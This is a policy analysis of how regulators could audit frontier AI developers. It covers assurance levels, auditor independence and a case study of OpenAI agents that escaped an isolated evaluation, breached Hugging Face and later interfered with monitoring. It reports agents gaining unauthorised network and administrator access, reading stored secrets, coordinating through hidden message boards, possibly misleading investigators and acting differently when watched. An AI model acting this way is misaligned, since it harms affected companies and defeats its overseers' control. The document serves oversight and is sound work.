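Suppose a developer announces that its filter for biological weapons now covers every product. The claim could be tested by the developer's internal auditors, a reviewer it hires, an auditor whom a regulator accredits or appoints, or the regulator's own examiners. The table's cost figures are rough estimates that a group of AI governance researchers published in January 2026.

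| Checker | Independence | Access | Skill | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Weakest, since the company employs them | Potentially everything, all year | Know the company; may lack AI specialists | Fast | Permanent staff |
| Reviewer the developer hires | Limited, since the developer chooses them and agrees the scope | Whatever the contract allows | Can be very high | Days to months | About $300,000 to $600,000 for a short review |
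| Auditor a regulator accredits or appoints | Stronger, if the regulator also controls selection and pay | Whatever the law requires | Depends on the standard for accreditation | Usually a yearly cycle | $1 million or more for an audit lasting months |
| Regulator's examiners | Strongest towards the company, though politicians may press them | Legal powers, which in the EU extend to source code | Often short of specialists | Slow to start | Public money |

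The people who can see the most evidence are the least independent. An internal auditor can look up the filter's settings at any time but works for the company that announced the change. An outside examiner is independent of the company but may not know that it has a separate platform for contractors. A regulator could combine access with independence by having internal auditors test every product and outside examiners repeat a random sample of the tests.

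### Internal audit at an AI company

Most AI developers have not documented an internal audit function, so a regulator would first have to get them to create one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how it might work. A chief audit executive would report to the board instead of to the managers whose work the audit team examines, and the board would approve an audit plan based on the company's main risks.

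The plan could cover three levels. At the model level, auditors would test whether the biology filter blocks dangerous requests when someone attacks it. At the system level, they would check whether the filter, the logs and the access limits work in the live products. At the governance level, they would check who may switch the filter off, who has to approve that, and whether the board is told.

Gomez and colleagues expect the results of model-level audits to go out of date fastest, because attackers find new methods and developers change their models. These audits also cost the most and delay releases the most. Governance audits are cheaper and their results last longer, so a company that wants to save money has a reason to do mostly those. A system-level audit of the contractors' platform would have caught Anthropic's eleven-month gap, in which a setting had switched off a filter that worked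 elsewhere, but a model-level or governance audit might have missed it.

An annual audit is probably too infrequent for the parts that change quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that a major model came out about every 110 days, which would mean three releases between audits. They recommend different intervals for different controls. They also favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The permanent staff could handle the most sensitive material, while the outsiders would add expertise and some independence.

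The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to make the board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about their risk management, but lets them decide how to organise the work. Reporting to the board gives auditors little protection if the founder dominates it. Auditors also can't make managers act. At TD Bank, auditors reported gaps and managers did little about them. A regulator should therefore ask to see the audit reports and what managers did about each finding.

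### Hiring a reviewer to check the safety framework

A developer can also pay outsiders to check whether it follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a review could work. At the time of writing, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning one. The reviewer could be an accounting firm, a law firm, a security company, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a combination of these.

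Homewood and colleagues divide the possible evidence into four types. Structural information, such as an organisation chart, shows how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural information, such as internal reports and system documentation, shows how it has turned its policies into procedures. Operational information, such as interviews, can show whether staff follow those procedures. Technical information comes from inspecting the code and monitoring systems. The structural and procedural documents are mostly design evidence, so a regulator that wants implementation or operating evidence should check that the reviewer saw operational and technical information.

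The reviewer also has to decide what compliance means. They can form an opinion from the framework as written, but it is more exact to turn each promise into controls and check them one by one. For example, a promise to "test safeguards before release" could become three controls: a named person signs the test report, the release system stays locked until they do, and the tested version is the one customers get. Reviewers can check each of these against records, but they could easily disagree about whether the original promise had been kept.

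The proposal includes a minimalist and a comprehensive version. In the minimalist version, a large accounting firm reviews structural documents, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't delay any release until the result is known. In the comprehensive version, an accounting firm and subject experts use all four types of evidence every 12 months. The company publishes a summary, shares the details privately with important outsiders, and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. A developer could truthfully say after either version that independent experts had reviewed its compliance, but the minimalist review would prove little more than that the framework exists.

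There is some evidence that reviews change behaviour. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell auditors about problems they have not raised with senior managers. Employees may also censor themselves if they fear the consequences. Homewood and colleagues treat whether a framework is good enough as a separate question from compliance, so a company with a weak limit, such as xAI's on dishonesty, could pass a compliance review.

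### Four levels of assurance

The January 2026 cost estimates come from a proposal for four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, given the length of the audit and what the auditor could see. A high level does not mean that a company's safeguards are good, because an auditor could be very confident that they are bad.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
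|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, records of computing use, safety cases, interviews across the company | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Faults outside the sample; long-running concealment |
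| AAL-3, high | Several years; the models' internal workings, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | No large training run took place without the auditor's knowledge | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections by several teams | The company kept to an agreed computing limit, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen; hardware altered before delivery |

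An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. To check the biology filter, the auditor would attack the public product and read the developer's description of what the filter covers. At AAL-2, the auditor could compare that description with a sample of logs and confirm that the tested version was the one in use. These checks would have exposed Anthropic's gap only if the sample had included the contractors' platform. An AAL-2 auditor has to assume that the sampled areas are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

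An auditor at AAL-3 should catch most deliberate concealment. Only an AAL-4 auditor starts by assuming that the company is trying to deceive them and may have tampered with the records. AAL-4's designers compare it to the checks in arms control treaties and consider it infeasible today. They guessed that AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026 and, with heavy investment, AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

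Current practice reaches AAL-1 at best. In January 2026, most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. The researchers counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at AAL-1. For that review, METR (2025) received an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. This is far more than a customer can see, but Anthropic supplied all of it.

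Rules have so far done little to give outside evaluators deeper access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that these evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. They also point out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. The AI Office could define it by specifying the minimum access for each type of claim.

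The January proposal would also have auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as FATF's assessors do when a country does not produce its evidence.

### How scope limits a conclusion

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July 2026. The activity that led to the breach had begun in May. OpenAI covered the earlier events in its own report, which the outside reviewers did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

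METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a slightly wider formal date range, starting on 26 June, but nearly all the data come from that one week. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned remediation.

The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but it cannot show whether OpenAI should have acted on earlier warnings or whether any control has improved since. METR and Redwood Research state these limits clearly. However, someone who heard only that independent experts had investigated the incident might well assume they had also checked the fixes.

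The other terms of the work show how much an auditor can depend on the company. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI, rather than the two originally planned, and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They had to request data because they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the reviewers could describe the scope and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text, and they reported that it had not. A regulator could require such a statement in every audit report.

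They also tested whether their data were complete. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, they received nearly 1,200, selected by a simple search for agents that had used a particular message board. They picked 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages that week. The same kind of test would have exposed TD Bank's missing payments.

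A completeness test covers only the dates in scope, so the choice of dates still matters. A regulator could set them, starting with the earliest known related event and ending after the repairs have been in place for some time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has also asked for deeper access in future investigations, including searches of training data to see how often similar incidents happened during training. Such a search would cover much of what the July window left out.

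### What happened when auditors' pay changed in Gujarat

METR and Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But they used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000, and any invited reviewer may worry about not being invited back. Most commercial auditors depend on their clients much more directly. The best evidence on how much this dependence matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

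Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Auditors needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, less than it usually cost to take and analyse the pollution readings, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

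Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. The study covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned half in each region to the new rules. Each of these plants had to use a randomly chosen auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the work and a modest profit. A separate technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

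Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new rules cut false passes by 80%, to about 6% of audits. The difference remained when Duflo and colleagues compared the same audit firms working under both systems, so the new rules didn't work simply by attracting more honest firms. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most.

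This last result is outcome evidence for a change in auditing, and such evidence is very rare. The result probably depended on the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants risked the most from an accurate report. Honest audits of AI developers might achieve much less if nobody acted on them.

The experiment changed four things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. There is some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Pollution is easier to remeasure than the quality of a safety case, and there are only a few frontier developers, compared with hundreds of plants in Gujarat.

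Rechecks deter falsification less when an auditor has few clients. If inspectors independently recheck 20% of plants, an auditor who falsifies readings at ten plants has an 11% chance of escaping detection (0.8^10). If a regulator rechecked 20% of whole AI audits, an auditor who falsified audits for two clients would have a 64% chance. The regulator could solve this by rechecking individual tests, since an audit might contain 200 of them and a 5% sample would include ten.

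### Audits that the law requires

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that, from 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. The law also covers the auditor's access and the publication of results.

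The Illinois law goes further than those in California and New York, but the developer still hires the auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat before the experiment. An AI audit will attract more public attention than a dye factory's, which should make false reports riskier. Even so, that arrangement failed in Gujarat, and Illinois has left out the central payment and random assignment of auditors that were part of the remedy.

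California has started by regulating auditors. One law creates a public register and bars unregistered people from offering AI audits, and another has a state agency bring together working groups to develop standards, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified at hearings on the bills. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. A register can exclude incompetent auditors, but registration alone is unlikely to make auditors truthful, since Gujarat also certified its auditors and some still filed false reports.

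The January proposal recommends creating a body like the PCAOB to set standards for AI auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation. It also calls for paying auditors in ways that don't make them dependent on the client. For instance, a regulator could charge every large developer a fee and assign the auditors itself. The proposed AAL-2 audit costs at least $1 million, about 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the Illinois law covers, so the cost shouldn't be prohibitive.

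Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests that each developer engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of its risk reports. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings.

Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that critics of Amodei's plan expect the evaluators to become too friendly with the staff. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, objected to Anthropic's right to redact sensitive material. Amodei had ruled out removing a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but an outsider can't easily tell why a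 paragraph is missing. An independent arbitrator who sees the full text could rule on disputed redactions.

### Protecting secrets on both sides

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without any of the developer's filters. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers, limiting each one to the files they need, recording what they open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. A developer can also divide the material among several auditors so that none sees everything.

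Technical methods may eventually reduce the need for trust. In a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer, an auditor can test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on small systems that were not in commercial use. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove mathematically, for example, that its system has not changed since the last audit, without revealing anything else. Such proofs still need too much computing power to be practical for large models.

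Many of the most useful checks don't require the model's weights. To check whether the biology filter covers every product, an auditor needs a list of products, traffic counts and a record of when the filter was on. These are commercially sensitive, but stealing them would not give anyone a dangerous model. Checks on misuse are harder because the auditor may have to read users' private conversations. The developer could remove names first, as long as someone else picks which conversations the auditor reads.

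Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to pass. Models may also react to an auditor. Krywko describes an August 2026 experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, in which models behaved differently depending on whom they believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to users they believed worked at AI labs. An auditor should therefore run at least some tests through accounts that look like those of ordinary customers.

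### Too few auditors

Stan reported that the six companies in the White House accord have until the end of December 2026 to hire an auditor, and there may not be enough qualified people. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody else can audit that role's work. He also says a million documents can be as useless to auditors as none, so they mainly need access to people.

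Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm, which knows how to test controls and manage conflicts of interest, with an organisation that knows how to evaluate models. The January proposal would also train and accredit academics, many of whom already have the technical skills. Former employees of AI companies are another source of auditors, but many own shares in those companies. The proposal would bar anyone with direct shares in the audited company from leading the audit. They could still help with a narrow technical task if they disclosed the shares.

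AI can do part of the work. METR and Redwood Research used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse more material than they could have read, but it made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time. The model was also one of those involved in the incident, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. An auditor could have a different company's model repeat part of the analysis, but the developer would have to agree to let a rival's model process its records. An open-weight model running on the developer's own computers would avoid this problem.

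A regulator can also save specialists for the work that needs them. Gomez and colleagues note that ordinary IT and security auditors already have many of the skills for system-level audits. These auditors could check whether a filter was running on every product, while the few people who know how to attack the filter test whether it works.

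## The tests applied to OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The central issue here is also whether a safeguard was running, and on which systems. OpenAI had a monitor that would probably have caught the agents, but it was not running on these tests. The company has since announced many changes, and a regulator would need to find out which ones it has made and whether they work.

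### What OpenAI knew, and when

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Its technical report of 26 August dates many of the events to the minute. The table combines that report with a blog post OpenAI published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What was known, and by whom | Which control changed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | None that OpenAI reports |
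| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation | None; staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over a shared software service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed shared credentials and blocked known weak points |
| 7 July | The leaders in charge did not know about the message board | None; OpenAI restarted the evaluations |
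| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board, apparently unnoticed | None |
| 19 July | The security tool raised another alert, and staff traced it to the evaluation | Staff began to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face | OpenAI blocked the evaluation, cut network access and required stronger isolation |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | OpenAI announced further restrictions on its research systems |

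The late-May observation is the earliest warning from staff in this record. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts it among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI does not say whom the team told, if anyone. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. A regulator would want the team's messages and the June incident file to find out whether those leaders never received the warnings or overlooked them.

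On 27 June the security tool detected a problem and staff found its source, but they let the evaluation continue. They apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the day before. Responders did not discover this until 5 July.

The repair that followed held for about two days. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and some 12 hours later three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. OpenAI restarted the evaluations on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents got through again, using a previously unknown flaw. The three failed attempts were therefore not enough to show that the repair worked. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it had found, but agents with strong hacking skills could still reach a shared service with its own internet connection, and no monitor was reading their reasoning.

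The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI did not know its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

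The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported shutting down every workload (a computing job or group of jobs) that used the family of research models involved, but they had missed a version, which they shut down on 29 July.

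### Done, required, being built or planned

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first large set of remedies on 18 August, and the two publications of 26 August added more. OpenAI introduced these remedies partly because of the breach and partly because of Astra, a new model that it believed might have reached the highest cybersecurity risk level in its safety framework. The company told reporters on 18 August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A regulator should therefore ask which fault each safeguard is meant to correct.

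| Status by OpenAI's wording | Commitments in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Done | A two-week pause in some training; removal of the shared service from the affected research environment; a system that pages staff about dangerous behaviour |
| Now required | Monitoring of all tool-using training and evaluation above a set capability level; stronger isolation for workloads that run untrusted code; a pause if staff cannot rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes |
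| Being built | Tools to stop evaluations across the company; automatic shutdown if staff do not answer a page; continuous attacks on OpenAI's own systems by its models |
| Planned | Monitoring of every workload in which a model has tools; fully automatic shutdown for severe problems; clearer rules on who may stop or restart a run; a revised safety framework |

OpenAI's technical report does not make these distinctions in its headings. Under "Changes made", it lists testing tools that OpenAI "is developing" and a response protocol that "will" settle who makes decisions. FATF's assessors generally give no credit for draft laws, and they would likewise ignore the tools and the protocol until both were in use.

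OpenAI also described a single control in different ways. On 18 August it wrote that it "now" required stronger isolation, and on 26 August that it was "implementing" more isolated environments. Both can be true, because OpenAI had paused a significant number of Astra workloads until it could move them to the new environments. But an outsider cannot tell from these statements how many workloads were isolated, paused or still running under the old arrangements.

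### Coverage, detection and response

For any monitor that relies on people to stop a dangerous event, there is a simple upper limit on how much it can achieve:

share of dangerous events stopped ≤ coverage × detection rate × timely response rate

Here coverage is the share of dangerous events that occur where the monitor is running. The detection rate is the share of covered events that the monitor detects, and the timely response rate is the share of detected events that staff act on before the harm occurs. The rates can be multiplied because each is conditional on the step before it. The product is only an upper limit because an order to stop may come in time and still fail, for example if agents have already moved to another system.

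The figures in the table are invented.

| Case | Coverage | Detection | Timely response | Most that could be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 68% |
| Better monitor | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 75% |
| Faster staff | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 81% |
| Excellent monitor, not switched on | 0 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0% |

At the starting rates, almost a third of dangerous events get through, even though all three rates look good. Training staff to respond faster would help a company more than spending its whole budget on a better monitor.

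In July, OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. They covered many of its main training runs and "a significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents, but OpenAI admitted that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It also wrote that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the monitor was good enough, but OpenAI had not switched it on where it was needed. In June, the security tool had detected the activity, but OpenAI did not respond.

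The claim that the current monitor recognises the July events also needs checking. OpenAI used what it had learned about the agents' behaviour to improve its monitoring for the investigation. If the deployed monitor includes those improvements, we should expect it to recognise those events. A fairer test would use incidents that were not used to adjust the monitor.

Measuring coverage by computing time can be misleading. If a company monitors 95% of its computing time and leaves out only its cybersecurity evaluations, but most of the dangerous events happen in those evaluations, coverage as the formula defines it is close to zero. A regulator should therefore ask for a separate figure for each type of work, starting with the riskiest.

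### An evidence file for three controls

Of OpenAI's commitments, its requirements for monitoring, pausing and isolation relate most closely to what went wrong. The table sets out what a regulator should demand before accepting that each one works. Compute records show which jobs ran on a company's processors, and when. A regulator can use them to check whether monitoring covered every job, because even unmonitored jobs leave an entry.

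| Evidence | Monitoring of tool-using training and evaluation | 30-minute pause rule | Isolation of workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | List of behaviours the monitor should catch; results on incidents not used to adjust it | Written definition of a severe alert; who may pause a run; what happens if nobody answers | Every possible route out of the environment, with at least two independent barriers on each |
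| Coverage, checked against compute records | Every tool-using job matched to a monitoring log, with a reason for each missing one | Share of jobs that on-call staff have the technical means to stop, at any hour | Every job listed as isolated, paused or exempt, with the name of whoever approved each exemption |
| Seeded tests | Harmless imitations of bad behaviour in each type of live job | Unannounced alerts, including at night and weekends | Harmless attempts to reach a forbidden address from each type of job |
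| Logs over a set period | Three months of operation, including every outage and change of threshold | Three months of alerts, with the times of page, decision and pause | Three months of blocked connections and changed settings |
| Real alerts | All incidents, including those that someone else noticed first | Outcome of every severe alert, including false alarms | Every escape or near escape, with its cause |
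| Independent validation | Outsiders choose the jobs and repeat some of the tests | Outsiders choose the time of the drill and read the case files | Outsiders attack the live environment |
| What would reopen the finding | An unmonitored job within the rule's scope, or an incident the monitor missed | A severe alert that staff neither ruled out nor acted on in time | An unapproved connection, or a new shared service that nobody has tested |

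The three-month period is a judgement call. It should also include at least one change of model, because a fault that appears only when engineers connect a new model to the monitor could otherwise go unnoticed.

OpenAI has published a fairly detailed design for its monitoring. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass possible problems to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The monitoring rule applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. The other was a research model of similar scale that OpenAI never intended to release. A regulator would need to know how OpenAI measures such a model's capability during training, because the agents first misused the shared service during training runs in May.

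OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches, so comparing the two gives a rough check on coverage. If tool-using jobs used 100 units of computing power in a month and the monitor used 14, it probably covered about 70 of those 100 units. The percentage varies a lot between workloads, so a shortfall would be a reason to look at individual jobs, but not proof that some went unmonitored.

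The number of seeded tests limits what they can show, as with a clean sample of bank alerts. If the monitor catches every imitation in 29 random tests, we can be 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of such behaviour. This applies only to the kinds of behaviour the testers imitate, and an agent may find another kind.

Under the pause rule, up to an hour could pass between OpenAI's monitoring system detecting a concern and staff pausing the activity, even if everyone met the targets. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detection. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and if they can't, they are "expected" to pause the activity. On 11 July, the agents shared Hugging Face's credentials with one another 26 minutes after their first success against its servers, so a pause an hour after that success would have been too late to prevent the sharing.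 OpenAI says the first alert would have come a day earlier, in which case a pause within an hour would have been soon enough.

The rule would help with one of the failures in June, when staff decided that a real problem was not serious enough to stop the evaluation. Now they have to pause unless they can show that there is no problem. But the rule applies to severe alerts from OpenAI's new monitoring system, and the alert on 27 June came from a separate security tool. The regulator should ask whether alerts from other tools also count, and who decides that an alert is severe. It could then compare response times under the rule with those before the breach. On 19 July staff took more than five and a half hours to respond, and on 27 June they did not stop the run.

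For isolation, compute records matter even more than the design. OpenAI's technical report describes two separate layers of network controls, meant to contain agents if one layer fails. This design is sensible, but it protects only the workloads inside the new environment. A company can easily overlook something even while searching for it, as OpenAI did with the model version it missed until 29 July. Comparing the list of isolated workloads with compute records of everything that ran would reveal such omissions.

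### What OpenAI has published since August

On 26 August OpenAI wrote that its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. It restarted the run two days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, says the restart came after the new safety and security requirements were in place. It does not give the share of workloads the requirements covered, any alert logs or the results of the validation. OpenAI had also restarted its evaluations in July after a repair, which failed within about a day. A regulator would want the record of who approved the August restart and what evidence they had.

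*Path to Astra* reports a seeded test in which OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the breach and added tempting targets that a model should leave alone. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to access them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is good news about Astra's own behaviour, but other safeguards were set only to observe, so the test does not show whether the monitor would have raised an alert, whether staff would have paused the run or whether the isolation would have held. OpenAI also does not say in the post how many tests it ran, and no attempts in 300 tests would be much stronger evidence than none in 20. A model might also behave better because it recognises a trap.

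OpenAI claims broader monitoring coverage in the system card for GPT-6 Astra. The steps it says it took to secure its internal work on Astra and similar models include "universal monitoring of full trajectories" (a trajectory is everything a model does and writes during a task) and an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. The claim of universal monitoring can be checked, because a single unmonitored job in the compute records would disprove it.

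In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to interfere with its monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Under the evidence file, that would be enough to reopen the finding on monitoring. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the problem, and a regulator should be more lenient with a company that finds and reports such a fault than with one that hides it. But OpenAI would have to show that the monitor now withstands interference before anyone accepted it as working.

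It is also unclear who inside OpenAI now checks the repairs. In August the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). OpenAI says an internal group of safety leaders and a committee of its foundation's board have reviewed the repairs. Spreading the work among teams might improve it if each team takes responsibility for its own systems. A regulator would still need to know who is responsible for each control and which other person tests it.

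Outside work has not yet filled this gap. METR and Redwood Research agreed not to assess OpenAI's remediation. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's understanding of what had happened, but that does not show whether the repairs work. OpenAI has published useful evidence about how the three controls are designed and several claims that it has implemented them, but very little that would let an outsider judge how they operate. It may hold much better evidence privately.

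### California's lawsuit and the demand from 15 states

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, tried to obtain more evidence with an investigative subpoena on 30 September, and sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. None of these allegations has yet been proved.

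Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his investigators about more than 80 cases of losing control of its agents in tests but had made only 27 of them public, Xinhua reported. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Bonta says the company answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

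OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, citing its technical report, the independent report, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehaving agents. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

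The two sides also describe the discovery of the breach differently. According to the complaint, OpenAI has itself said that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says that it began investigating because of its own alert on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. The alert logs and the messages between the companies should settle this, and any adequate evidence file would include them.

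The difference between 80 and 27 incidents may have arisen because OpenAI withheld embarrassing cases, because it published only those that met some threshold of seriousness, or because investigators used a broader definition. To decide between these explanations, a regulator would need the full list of incidents, the date OpenAI learned of each one, and the reason for not disclosing each one it left out.

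The penalties are unlikely to matter much to a company of OpenAI's size. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, so 80 violations by each would cost $400,000 in total. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state is also asking for repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits and orders to change the company's practices. An order requiring OpenAI to produce coverage figures and alert logs could be more useful to the public than the penalties.

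Attorneys general from 15 other states had sent OpenAI a joint letter. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told the company to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach "unless and until" it could show that it could test safely. They also demanded that it preserve its records and protect employees who report harmful conduct. This puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, as FATF puts it on a country. But the announcement does not specify what evidence would be enough, a standard that the evidence file could supply. Without one, OpenAI is free to decide for itself that it has met the condition.

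Banning testing would also be risky, because OpenAI uses these evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. If it stopped measuring hacking ability, it might unknowingly release a dangerous model. The letter is better read as a call to delay testing until the isolation and monitoring around it have passed their own tests.

European officials have stronger powers to demand evidence, but it is unclear whether their incident-reporting rules cover models that a company uses only internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the rules may not apply to the research model that did most of the work in the breach. A similar doubt arose in September, when OpenAI confirmed its role in an incident where agents filled a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure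 framework within weeks* reports that the incident did not clearly fit the European categories and that, according to Reuters, OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks.

### Cost, gaming and secrecy

Most of the burden on OpenAI comes from controls it has already decided to require. Monitoring uses 20% as much computing power as the work it watches, and OpenAI says the new security work has also caused long delays to its research. A company could reasonably object to collecting extra evidence on top of this, but matching job records to monitoring logs is mostly a database task, and unannounced drills take little computing power. False alarms may be the larger burden. If staff have to pause valuable training runs every night for no good reason, they will want to raise the threshold, just as NatWest's staff switched off rules that produced too many alerts. The regulator should therefore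 ask for the number of false alarms as well as a record of every threshold change.

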